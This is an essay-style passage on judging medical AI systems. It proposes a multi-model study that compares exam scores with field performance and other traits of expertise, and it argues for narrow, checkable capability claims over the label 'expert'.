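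In November, Utah officials drafted general rules for AI in medicine. Under the draft, a review is "meaningful" only if a licensed clinician evaluates each patient's output before the patient receives it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). By that definition, only the acne pilot's first stage has meaningful review. The later stages still produce evidence about the system, but they protect future patients more than the patient whose prescription was wrong.

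### A study that could decide the dispute

Testing whether exam scores are a sign of the other traits requires a study of many systems, not a pilot of one. Online general practice would be a good setting for such a study. Patients would describe a problem in writing, and a model or a doctor would ask questions, order tests, decide what to do and follow up for two months. As in Utah's first stage, a physician would approve everything before it reached the patient, but would keep the original decision on record. After the two months, when most diagnoses are clearer, other doctors would measure field performance by grading the original decisions without knowing who or what had made them.

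The models would have to come from separate training runs and be similar in size and age, so that shared ancestry or differences in size or age could not create the correlations. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 between exam scores and field performance while holding six other traits constant takes about 35 models, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 91, slightly more than a simple correlation would need. No one has 35 unrelated models at the level of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the researchers would probably have to train smaller ones, and the results might not hold for the strongest models. If they had to mix sizes, they could use the method from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which estimates capabilities separately from size and predicted results on unseen tests better than an earlier approach.

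The study would measure each trait in two ways:

| Trait | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A new licensing exam | Short written answers about recent cases |
| Reliability | The same questions repeated and reworded | The same simulated patient on different days |
| Calibration | Stated confidence | Choosing when to decline, with a penalty for errors |
| Practical skill | Interviewing an actor who plays a patient | Ordering tests in real clinic software |
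| Error detection | Errors planted in a colleague's notes | The candidate's own past mistakes |
| Problem formulation | Flawed questions mixed with sound ones | Patients whose first complaint is misleading |
| Sustained work | A simulated patient followed for weeks | A backlog of test results to sort and act on |

If the two measures of a trait disagree, at least one of them is measuring something else. Their agreement also shows how much random error they contain, which affects the main analysis. For simplicity, combine the six traits other than knowledge into one score. The weight that the exam score deserves in predicting field performance, once that combined score is known, is

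weight of exam = (E − T × L) ÷ (1 − L²)

where E is the correlation of exam scores with field performance, T is that of the other traits with field performance, and L is the correlation between exam scores and the other traits.

Take E = 0.6, T = 0.8 and L = 0.75. The weight is (0.6 − 0.6) ÷ 0.44 = 0, so the exam adds nothing once the other traits are known. The weight is also 0 when E = 0.08, T = 0.8 and L = 0.1. But in the first case the exam is a good sign of the other traits and a useful guide for anyone who hasn't measured them, while in the second it is nearly useless. The researchers therefore have to report L as well as the weight.

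Random error could also mislead researchers. If it made up 30% of the variation in the combined score, the weight in the first case would appear to be 0.30 instead of 0, and the exam would seem to provide information that the other traits did not. With two measures of each trait, researchers can estimate the random error and correct for it.

Doctors would do the same tasks and tests, and trainees would take part too, so that restricted range did not hide the links between traits in people. The main possible results would favour different positions:

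| Result | Position it favours |
|---|---|
| Exam scores go with the other traits and with field performance about as strongly in models as in doctors | Exam parity is good evidence of expertise |
| Exam scores go with both in doctors but not in models | The human inference does not carry over to machines |
| Exam scores are only weakly linked to both, in doctors as well as models | The traits are loosely linked even in people |
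| Exam scores predict field performance even when the other traits are held constant | Knowledge matters in its own right, or the list of traits is incomplete |

To help explain the result, the researchers could make two copies of each model in the study and train one copy on thousands of extra exam questions. If that copy's exam score rose but nothing else improved, buyers would need to know how a model got its score before they could infer anything from it.

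The study would also suggest a standard for single models. Averaging scores across the traits would be a bad standard, since great knowledge could hide dangerous overconfidence. A minimum for each trait is better, but the minimums have to be realistic in combination. If nine in ten doctors reached each of seven minimums and the traits were unrelated, only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of doctors would reach all seven. The researchers should set the minimums from the whole profiles of doctors who deserve their colleagues' and patients' trust, and require the same of a model.

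### Cost and training to the test

The exams would take the least work. Truong and colleagues describe a method, long used in human testing, that chooses each question based on the answers so far. Across 172 models and 22 benchmarks, it estimated accuracy to within 2% using 1% to 18% of the questions. No similar method shortens a two-month follow-up. If 35 models and 35 doctors each handled 100 patients, and two doctors each spent 15 minutes grading every case, grading alone would take 3,500 hours. Hospitals would also have to find 7,000 patients who agreed to take part.

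By the time the results appeared, developers would have replaced most of the models. The findings about how the traits are linked might still hold if developers had not changed their training methods too much.

Companies might change their models because of the study. Once they know that buyers look at a certain calibration test, they have a reason to train for it. This is welcome if the models become better calibrated, but harmful if they learn only the test's format. Having two measures helps here too, because the researchers could publish one and keep the other secret. If a model improved only on the published measure, that would show it had learned only the format. The researchers would still need new secret tasks regularly, and someone other than the developers to run them.

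### Whether to drop the word "expert"

Most decisions do not need such a large study, because they do not depend on all the abilities that make up expertise. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend matching the evidence to the possible harm, so a claim about sorting emergency patients needs strict conditions and independent replication, while a claim about puzzle games needs much less. They also point out that a benchmark too narrow to support a broad claim can still support a narrow one.

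A narrow claim for the acne system might read: "In adults with mild or moderate acne, this version chooses a treatment that a dermatologist would accept in at least 95% of cases, and it refers anyone whose spots may not be acne." A regulator could check every part of that claim. Calling the system an "expert" would add no information and would encourage people to trust it with problems the claim doesn't cover, such as assessing a mole.

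Narrow claims cover only situations that someone anticipated, but people consult experts partly for situations that nobody foresaw. Thousands of separate claims about one general-purpose model would also be hard for a patient or a small firm to use. There is a case for keeping the word "expert" for systems that meet a minimum standard on every trait of expertise, within a named field and with named tools, much as a medical licence covers cases that the examiners never asked about. Until a system has passed such a test, a description of the tasks it has done well, and of who checked them, is more useful to buyers than the label.
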